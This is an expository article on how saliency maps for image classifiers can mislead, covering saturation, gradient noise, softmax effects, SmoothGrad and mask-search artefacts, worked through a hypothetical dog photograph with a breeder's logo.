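# Misreading Saliency Maps: Shortcuts, Saturation and Confirmation Bias

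## What saliency maps show and why they can be read in more than one way

A saliency map is a picture that gives each part of an input, usually an image, a score for its importance to the output of a machine-learning model. Bright or warm colours mark the high scores. An attribution method is the procedure that computes them. In machine learning the same pictures also go by the names sensitivity map, heat-map and pixel attribution map. (Vision scientists use "saliency map" for something else, a prediction of where people's eyes will land first.)

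Demand for saliency maps grew after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps* that such networks are hard to understand because their computations are very long and their inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own. A medical risk score built from age and heart rate has neither problem. A saliency map links the input directly to the output without explaining the computation between them.

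### What an image classifier computes

A colour photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. From these the network computes one score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it knows, such as "dog" or "cat", and its answer for the image $x$ is the class with the highest score. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

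If a classifier gives an image scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 2 for fox, the probability of "dog" is about 0.84. If the cat and fox scores drop to 1 and 0, that probability rises to about 0.98, even though the dog score is still 5. A map of the probability can therefore highlight pixels that lower the cat score without raising the dog score. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

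Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. They say such claims assume that each part contributes independently of the rest, though they don't endorse that assumption. It could fail if, for example, a classifier responds to a snout and an ear only when both are present. No single number for the ear would then describe its importance.

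### Three families of method

Gradient methods measure sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues start from the simplest possible classifier, a weighted sum of pixel values, whose weights show directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network has no such weights, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the gradient: for each pixel, the rate at which the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. The map plots the size of these rates,

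$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

and for colour images it takes the largest of the three values at each pixel. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, though nothing in the formula requires it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raised an awkward objection: for a classifier that really is a weighted sum, the gradient is the same whatever the photograph, so it cannot show what mattered in this one. In deep networks the problem is smaller, but it does not go away.

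The gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, once the score has reached a plateau (saturation). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph $x$. It adds up the gradients along the way:

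$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $x_i$ is one pixel value. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the map divides the whole change in output among the pixels.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the change in output among the inputs. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on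 the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients is zero at every black pixel, so the pixels of a black dog get no credit.

Class activation maps come from inside the network. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image, and in its last convolutional layer each detector has a feature map, a small grid that records where its pattern occurred. The original version of the technique needed a network of a particular design. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, removes that restriction. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero:

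$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In two common networks the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide. The software that enlarges the grid then blends neighbouring cells, which produces a soft blob regardless of the fine detail in the evidence.

Mask methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered each part of a picture in turn with a grey square and recorded how the classification changed. Fong and Vedaldi replaced the square with a mask, a map of values from 0 to 1 that sets which pixels to keep and which to delete, and used an optimiser to search for the best one. Deleting a pixel means blurring it, replacing it with noise or painting it a constant colour. Their deletion game is to find the smallest region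 whose removal makes the score collapse, and their preservation game is to find the smallest region that alone keeps the score high. The two games can select different regions for the same model. If a dog and a smaller logo are each enough for the model to answer "dog", preservation keeps only the logo, while deletion has to remove both.

Designers of mask methods also decide how much to constrain the mask's shape. Fong and Vedaldi penalise ragged masks, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search only among smooth masks of a fixed area. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, put no constraint on shape because they did not want human visual expectations to bias the result. Their procedure discards pixels for as long as the model's confidence stays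 above a threshold.

### Biased data and biased readers

A dataset bias is a pattern in how people collected a dataset that links a feature to a label but isn't part of the task. Carter and colleagues mention that dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a mole they already suspect, so rulers appear more often in their photographs of cancer. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, list several ways these biases arise. Collectors favour certain scenes or the images a keyword search returns. Photographers frame the same object in similar ways, and one annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". The pictures that represent everything outside the labelled category may also be too few or too similar, and they think this bias receives the least attention.

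A shortcut is a feature that a model has learned to use and that predicts the label because of bias in the dataset. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that relies on shortcuts to a student who learns a chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. A classifier that has learned to recognize grass instead of cows also does well until it is shown a cow on a beach. The paper also describes a toy dataset of stars and moons in which the moons are smaller and each shape always appears in the same two corners. A model could sort these pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and each rule would give the right answers on new pictures from the same source.

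A map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Everyday explanations often have one property without the other. If a man declines a dinner because he dislikes the host but says he has an early start, his explanation is plausible but not faithful. Someone who admits to choosing a restaurant for its green awning may be giving a faithful explanation that nobody finds plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

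Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people do this unwittingly, even when they have no stake in the answer. In a well-known puzzle, someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to discover the rule by proposing other triplets. A person who suspects "successive even numbers" will typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident. But 8, 10, 12 would also fit if the rule were "any increasing numbers", and only a triplet such as 3, 5, 9 could expose the mistake.

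### Two maps of one photograph

In an invented example, a classifier receives a photograph of a brown dog in a field, with a breeder's faint logo in the bottom right corner, and labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.97. Many of the dog pictures in its training set came from that breeder's website. Two attribution methods produce different maps for this same classifier and photograph. One map is fragmented, with specks on the logo, on blades of grass, along one ear and in the empty sky. The other is smooth, with a single warm patch over the dog's head and chest and nothing in the corner.

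The fragmented map has at least five possible readings.

- The classifier uses a shortcut. The logo went with dogs in the training set, and the specks in the corner are faithful.
- The evidence is legitimate but scattered. The edge of an ear, a patch of fur and a claw are all good signs of a dog, and they do not touch each other.
- The score is saturated. The dog's face supports the answer so strongly that small changes to it no longer matter, and the map shows whatever is left.
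- The specks are gradient noise. The derivative of the score may fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, so a slightly different photograph would put the specks elsewhere.
- The specks are an artefact of optimisation. If a search produced the map, it may have found an odd pattern of deletions that upsets the network and that no ordinary photograph contains.

These readings can be true at the same time, since the specks on the logo might be real and those in the sky noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote in *SmoothGrad* that one cannot know in advance whether such noise reflects how a network classifies or has more superficial causes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described the matter as uncertain.

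The smooth map looks more reassuring, perhaps rightly, because a classifier that has learned what dogs look like could well produce it. But the smoothness may come from the method. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, some mask methods allow only smooth shapes, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Any of these can make a small logo fade into the background. If the map follows the dog's outline, that outline may also come from the photograph itself. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp black-and-white edge in the picture can then appear in the map even when the underlying scores contain no edge.

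Nickerson calls an observation diagnostic when it fits one hypothesis better than its rivals, which is measured by the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. Suppose that a method puts specks in the corner for 80 of every 100 classifiers that use the logo, and for 60 of every 100 that do not. Someone who thought a shortcut was 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 13% after seeing the specks, even though the map looks like a discovery.

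### What hangs on the choice

Suppose an animal rescue charity wants to use the classifier to sort photographs sent in by the public, none of which will carry the breeder's logo. High accuracy on spare pictures from the original collection doesn't show that the classifier will work on these photographs, because the spare pictures contain the logo too. So the staff look at the saliency maps. If they dismiss the specks on the logo as noise when the specks reflect a shortcut, they will deploy a classifier that misses dogs. If they mistake noise for a shortcut, they will reject a sound classifier or spend weeks gathering new photographs to fix a fault it doesn't have.

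The smooth map is arguably the more dangerous of the two because it gives nobody a reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge believes is the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge a saliency map's faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the map. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls the lack of a ground truth for explanations the big issue with all of these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated problems caused by altering the images from problems in the model or the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, formal conditions such as completeness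 that a method must satisfy. Axioms can rule out some faults in the method, but they don't establish how far any one map can be trusted to show whether this classifier relies on the logo.

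## How saturation and gradient noise produce misleading fragments

Even a numerically exact gradient map can mislead, because saturation can leave the pixels that produced the answer with gradients close to zero.

### A saturated function with three inputs

The problem already appears in a function small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.01\,x_3$$

Suppose $x_1$ stands for a dog's face, $x_2$ for its chest and $x_3$ for a blade of grass, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. With all three present, the output is 1.01. The face and chest add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so fading either one slightly doesn't change the output. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is therefore (0, 0, 0.01). Saliency-map software usually rescales the scores so that the largest appears at full brightness, which makes the grass the only bright spot in the picture even though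 it supplies about 1% of the output.

Deleting one part at a time does no better. Deleting only the face leaves the output at 1.01, because the chest alone reaches the cap. The output falls from 1.01 to 0.01 only when both are deleted. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a capped sum of two inputs to show that gradient methods and deletion methods share this weakness.

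Integrated gradients handles the example well. On the straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), every input equals $\alpha$, so the sum $x_1 + x_2 = 2\alpha$ reaches the cap halfway along. The gradient for the face is 1 before that point and 0 after it:

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

The chest also gets 0.5 and the grass gets 0.01, so the three values add up to the full 1.01. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a reference input instead of taking a derivative. With a reference of all zeros, it gives the same three values.

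Saturation also occurs in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave a photograph to Inception, an ImageNet classifier, which labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blackened those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the new gradient map was still brightest outside the camera. That would be strange if the map showed the network's evidence. The probability alone doesn't prove that the blackened pixels were irrelevant, since deleting the dog's face didn't change the score either.

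They then took thirty random photographs and brightened each one gradually from black. For most of them, the probability levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw class scores and the outputs of the network's intermediate layers levelled off too. They hypothesize that the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well. If so, saturation is normal in good classifiers, and we shouldn't expect better training to remove it.

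### What the softmax does to a map

The softmax causes a second kind of saturation. With two classes, the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference between the raw scores (logits):

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla P_1 = P_1(1 - P_1)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

The factor $P_1(1-P_1)$ is the same for every pixel, so it changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. It is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.0099 when the probability is 0.99, so a confident answer makes the map about 25 times dimmer. Rescaling the brightness gives the same picture as a map of the difference $S_1 - S_2$. A map of $S_1$ alone can look different, because it omits everything that lowers the rival's score.

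With more classes, the derivative becomes

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

The sum includes class $c$ itself. Moving that term out of the sum leaves

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \nabla S_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}$$

The dimming factor remains, but the map now subtracts a weighted average over the rival classes. Each rival's weight $q_k$ is its share of the remaining probability. In the earlier example with scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 2 for fox, the cat has a weight of 73% and the fox 27%. If the cat and the fox exchanged scores, the probability of "dog" would stay at 0.84 but the weights would swap. Pixels that affect the fox score would become more prominent, even if the gradients of all three scores did not change.

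With two classes, the softmax shrinks the gradient by the same factor at every pixel, so it can't make the grass brighter than the face. A plateau inside the network can, because it shrinks the gradient for some features but not others. Using raw scores removes the effect of the softmax but not that of the plateau.

### Why integrated gradients can still look speckled

In the three-input function, the flat half of the path adds nothing to the attributions of the face or the chest because their gradients there are exactly zero. In a real network, however, the output can be flat along the path but steep in other directions. Suppose a score rises by 5 for each unit of brightness in one pixel and falls by 5 for each unit in its neighbour. Brightening both by one unit leaves the score unchanged, but integrated gradients adds 5 to one pixel's attribution and subtracts 5 from the other's. The attributions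 still satisfy completeness because the two errors cancel in the total.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the class score had made 90% of its total rise and computed attributions for the two parts separately. Across 2,500 ImageNet photographs, a version of Inception reached that point after 28% of the path on average. The remaining 72% accounted for only a tenth of the rise in the score, but the total magnitude of its attributions was about 2.5 times that of the first part. The ratio was 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19. Individual gradients in the second part were smaller, but there were far more of them.

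So the finished map mostly reflects the flat part, where the output barely changed. For Inception, the map's cosine similarity (1 means an identical pattern) was 0.88 with the flat part and only 0.63 with the steep part. Maps made from the steep part alone looked cleaner and did better in a test that blanked out pixels in order of importance, although such tests feed the network unnatural images.

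Attributing the probability instead of the raw score only partly solves the problem. The gradient at each step on the path is then multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which suppresses gradients on a plateau near 1 but not on one at 0.6. Because this factor weights some steps more than others, the softmax can change the pattern of an integrated-gradients map even with two classes.

A year later, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) examined the geometry of the integration path in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. For one photograph, the slope along the path was close to zero after about the first 30%, while the full gradient stayed large. Gradients at different steps also tended to point in similar directions, so the errors accumulated. Their method chooses the path step by step, each time changing only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not reached their final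 values. This steers the path away from regions with large gradients.

Researchers tested Guided Integrated Gradients on paths that started at a photograph, passed through two random points and returned. They argue that each pixel should end with an attribution of zero, because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. The method's mean squared error was between a fifth and a little over a quarter of that of the original Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that less noise accumulates, but it doesn't establish that the remaining scores reflect what the network used. A path that avoids steep gradients may also avoid informative ones.

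Later methods tried other ways to avoid the plateau. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) aimed to focus on the part of the path where the score changes, and *IG2* (2024) changed both the baseline and the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds the image's coarse structure first and its fine texture later. It uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between baseline and image into simple patterns ordered by size.

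They compared methods by taking the network's average confidence as pixels are added, highest-scoring first, and subtracting its average confidence as pixels are removed in the same order. On ImageNet with the network ResNet18, their method scored 0.342 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.159. Their method came first in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. They say that the mathematical case for their path does not guarantee a faithful map. For example, a faint logo's detail may appear only after the dog's outline has brought the score to its plateau. The logo would then get little credit, even if it could have produced the answer alone.

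*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over many baselines along the straight line between the original baseline and the image. It proves that this is equivalent to a single pass in which later steps never weigh less than earlier ones. But the model's output is often flat at later steps. With uniform sampling, the attributions for the three-input function become (0.125, 0.125, 0.005), which doubles the grass's prominence relative to the face. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the single image at each step with a distribution of images and follows the model's average response as more information about the input becomes available.

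*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) addresses the plateau more directly. At each step, its method divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving larger shares to pixels with larger squared gradients. A flat step has almost no change to divide, so erratic gradients there have little effect on the map. Averaged over the experiments, the maps were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, but the average lead on tests of fidelity to the model was only 0.44%. Myana and colleagues point out that these tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they cannot detect noise that leaves the ranking unchanged.

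Their formula keeps the shares fairly even unless the gradients differ a lot, so a map can become steadier without becoming more faithful. With the setting they found effective for images, the grass in the three-input function would receive about 0.27 of the total of 1.01, although it would still rank last. This small example is a harsh test, because the right setting depends on the scale of the gradients.

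### Abrupt gradients and random starting weights

Abrupt changes in the gradient can also cause speckle. Many image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU's output changes gradually, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that switches on when its input exceeds 10. At an input of 9.99, multiplying the gradient by the input gives an importance of 0. At 10.01, the importance is 10.01, although the unit's output is only 0.01.

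A deep network contains many of these switches, and a tiny change to a photograph flips some of them. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed by a substantial fraction of the largest value in the whole gradient.

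A one-pixel formula shows how this can happen. Let the score be

$$S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The wiggle never moves the score by more than 0.01, but its derivative is $10\cos(1000x)$, so the total gradient swings between −9 and 11 while the underlying trend has a slope of 1. A map made from thousands of such pixels would look like static, even though a visible change of the same size to any of them would move the score by almost the same amount.

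Researchers disagree about how much of the speckle to attribute to these jumps. Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) that noise arises when irrelevant features pass through ReLUs, and they filtered out weak signals layer by layer. Depth also appears to matter. Myana and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients looked more like white noise as networks got deeper.

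Random starting weights can also produce misleading fragments, because training changes a network's weights only where doing so reduces errors on the training images. In a classifier that is a plain weighted sum of pixels, for example, ordinary training adjusts each weight in proportion to its pixel's value. If a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image, its weight never changes. The gradient map then shows that weight's random starting value, as if the corner mattered.

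In deep networks the effect is less easy to trace but large. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random choices, and all reached an accuracy of between 87% and 89%. For each photograph they took the average of the 30 gradient maps as the signal and the spread around it as the noise:

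$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

Here $\mu$ contains each pixel's average score across the networks, and $\sigma$ contains its standard deviation. The ratio was 0.59 for plain gradients, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. It was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid leaves less room for variation. In a separate comparison, giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also contributes. The ratio rose with network width and fell with extra depth and ReLUs.

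In this experiment, "noise" means whatever differs between networks, but two networks with the same accuracy may use different features. Woerl and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the variation, and they stress that their results don't make any of the methods bad. They recommend averaging over many networks, which suits someone who wants to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. The animal rescue charity, however, has one classifier to judge, and an average over 30 others could hide a fault that only its classifier has.

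### Whether averaging removes noise or signal

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to deal with abrupt gradients. Its average over $n$ noisy copies of the image is

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. For the wiggly score above, the average is very close to 1, the slope of the trend, which is surely the more useful answer.

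The same SmoothGrad procedure barely helps with the three-input function. Even with 20% noise, the face and chest together almost never fall below the cap. The average gradient is about 0.0002 for each of them and 0.01 for the grass, so the grass is still the only bright spot after rescaling. SmoothGrad can make a saturated map look tidier without making it any less misleading.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging discards anything real. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that speckle reflects ReLU networks' actual reliance on fine detail. On their measure of how much of a map consists of fine variation, the raw gradient of a small ReLU network averaged 0.390, and SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.286. When they trained the same design with smoothed ReLUs, the raw gradient averaged only 0.202, which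 is good evidence that much of the speckle originates in the network. They call the difference between the raw and smoothed maps an explanation gap and treat it as a loss of faithfulness.

That measure gives the raw gradient a perfect score by definition, and so does the one in Ye and Farnia (2024). *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* proves that as the noise level $\sigma$ rises, its bound on a map's sensitivity to the training data falls and its bound on the map's distance from the raw gradient grows. The paper calls this distance a loss of fidelity, but it is a loss only if the raw map was right about importance. The wiggly score suggests how both sides could have a point, because the function does react sharply to fine detail, but that reaction contributes almost nothing to the output.

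SmoothGrad itself has also drawn objections. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. For a smooth function the two descriptions are compatible, because averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise gives the gradient plus such a series. The series explains little for the raw scores of a ReLU network, because their higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, yet SmoothGrad still changes the map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) raises a more practical problem. Some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range for images, and the paper puts the resulting noise at up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.

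The clearest sign that smoothing may remove real signal comes from retina photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored maps by how well they picked out regions that human annotators had marked, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.5 is chance. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised the score on ImageNet photographs from 0.655 to 0.773 for one network, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 on 165 retina images used to detect diabetic eye disease. Agreement with annotators measures whether a map is plausible, so a faithful map could still score badly. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if averaging helps with large objects but washes out small, scattered evidence, which a breeder's logo resembles much more closely.

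### How to tell saturation from a shortcut

Suppose a logo adds a fixed amount to the dog score. Its gradient does not vanish, and it gets the same credit on every path and from every baseline that lacks it. Features behind a plateau behave differently, as the three-input function shows.

| Calculation at (1, 1, 1) | Face | Chest | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0), straight path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
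| Baseline (0, 0, 0), face before chest | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Baseline (0, 0, 0), chest before face | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Baseline (0, 1, 0), straight path | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Every row satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight path because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. That is a reasonable convention, but either input alone would still have been enough. If a map changes a lot between reasonable paths or baselines, saturation is a likely reason but not the only one, since a black baseline hides a black logo whether or not the score has saturated.

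Looking along the path is more informative than comparing finished maps. In the camera photograph, the bright pixels lay on the camera while the image was still dim, and the area above the camera gained importance only as the image approached full brightness. Specks that appear this late probably come from the plateau. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the model's output along the path together with the gradients. If the logo gains importance while the output rises steeply, the case for a shortcut is stronger.

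Comparing the raw-score map with the probability map can help distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against its rivals. A speck that appears only in the probability map may mark evidence against a rival class, while a logo that raises the dog score should normally appear in both maps. With two classes, a change only in overall brightness suggests an effect of the softmax and isn't evidence about the logo.

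All these checks have trouble with a shortcut that is itself saturated. Suppose $x_2$ represents the breeder's logo instead of the dog's chest. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the gradient map leaves the logo's corner dark even though the logo alone would produce the answer "dog". Covering only the logo or only the face doesn't change the answer. The reliance on the logo becomes visible only when the face is missing, as it may well be in some of the photographs the public sends to the charity. A real image has thousands of pixels, so finding the right combination to delete requires a search, which can also run into plateaus.

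## How mask methods trade scattered evidence for smooth shapes

A mask search tests combinations of pixels, so it can in principle discover that either a logo or a face is enough to support the network's answer. But a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 pixels, and a search that may delete any set of them will often find one that changes the answer only by disrupting the network's processing. Most designers therefore allow only smooth masks, which exclude many of these misleading fragments but also some scattered evidence that the network does use.

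### The deletion and preservation objectives

Fong and Vedaldi give each pixel $u$ a mask value $m(u)$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the altered photograph and $f_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$, the deletion game solves

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term adds up how much the mask deletes and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, a price per pixel. The second term is the probability that remains. The preservation game charges for the pixels it keeps and rewards a high probability:

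$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The search starts from a mask and repeatedly adjusts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, 300 times in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments. The starting mask matters when the score is saturated. In the earlier function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.01x_3$, slightly fading the face or the chest changes nothing, so a deletion search that begins with the whole photograph has no slope to follow for either one. Fong and Vedaldi instead begin with a blurred circle in the middle of the picture, just large enough to produce 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole picture would. In the three-input function, this is like starting with the face and chest both deleted. The search leaves them deleted because restoring either one raises the output. Starting this way avoids the flat region, but the search may also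 tend to stay near the middle of the picture, far from a logo in the corner.

### Patterns that confuse the network

The deletion objective rewards any mask that lowers the class probability, whether or not the mask removes evidence. Fong and Vedaldi warn that such searches strongly tend to produce artefacts. In one of their examples, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet correctly recognised a cup with high confidence, and the mask that suppressed this prediction added structured swirls along the cup's rim. In another, the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole, which was the natural solution. Someone who saw only that mask might conclude that the network recognises poles by the sky behind them.

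Networks learn from ordinary photographs, and training does little to control how they respond to pictures unlike those in the training data. Deleting pixels produces such pictures. Replacing the pixels with a constant colour or noise is riskier than blurring them, because it creates sharp contrasts. Artefacts from deletion reveal little about how a network treats normal photographs, although Fong and Vedaldi regard them as informative about the network.

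In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) tested an unrestricted mask search. It started from a plain grey picture and restored parts of a photograph, with a separate mask value for each colour channel of each pixel. They searched for masks that would "explain" the class the network considered least likely, and found one for all 1,000 photographs they tried, on each of four networks. One network classified a masked lizard photograph as a limousine with a probability of 1. So a mask that keeps a class's probability high does not show that the photograph contains evidence for that class.

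### What smoothness costs

Fong and Vedaldi add three remedies to the deletion game. They shift the photograph by a few pixels at random during the search (jitter), so that the mask cannot depend on exact alignment. They replace the full-size mask with a grid of 28 × 28 cells, which they enlarge eightfold and blur. And they penalise total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring mask values. The objective becomes

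$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau), m))\big]$$

Here $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between a cell and its neighbours, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over the random shifts $\tau$. The usual settings are $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$.

If every cell is either fully kept or fully deleted, the middle sum counts the borders between kept and deleted cells. A deleted block of 4 × 4 cells has 16 borders, while 16 isolated cells have four each, or 64 in total. The total variation penalty is therefore 0.16 for the block and 0.64 for the scattered cells, while the size penalty is 0.0016 for both. To score better than the block, the scattered mask must lower the probability by 0.48 more, almost half of the range from 0 to 1.

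Suppose a classifier depends mainly on faint marks scattered across the picture. Deleting 16 cells that contain the marks lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.97 to 0.10, while deleting the best 4 × 4 block on the dog lowers it only to 0.50. With the shape penalty added, the scattered mask scores about 0.74 and the block about 0.66, so the search returns the block, which has the lower score. The map shows a compact patch on the dog, even though the marks matter more to the classifier. Because the penalty depends only on the mask's shape, it penalises a scattered shortcut just as heavily as a scattered artefact.

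Real masks have softer edges than this, which reduces the penalty. With $\beta = 3$, a border that the mask crosses in four steps of 0.25 adds a penalty of $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.0625$ instead of 1. This mostly helps compact shapes, because an isolated cell can soften its edges only by growing into a blob or by deleting less.

The penalty affects a single small logo less than scattered marks, because a one-cell logo has only four borders and adds 0.04 to the penalty. The blur is a bigger obstacle because, at the settings used, it leaves a single deleted cell only about 30% deleted at its centre. To remove the logo properly, the mask must also delete part of the surroundings.

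Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks missed very small objects, which they attributed to the size and total variation penalties. They also tested the masks on about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes in a pointing game, where a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the named object. The masks scored 37.5%, while blurring a circle of fixed size at one position after another scored 45.4%. Some of the masks' misses may be faithful to what the network used, but the much simpler procedure did better with the same kind of blur, which suggests that the search for a mask overlooked evidence.

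### The spoon in the chocolate sauce

Smooth masks can expose dataset bias when the cue is compact. Fong and Vedaldi ran the deletion game on a photograph of a spoon and a jar full of sauce, which GoogLeNet classified as "chocolate sauce". The mask picked out the spoon, although one would expect the jar to matter most.

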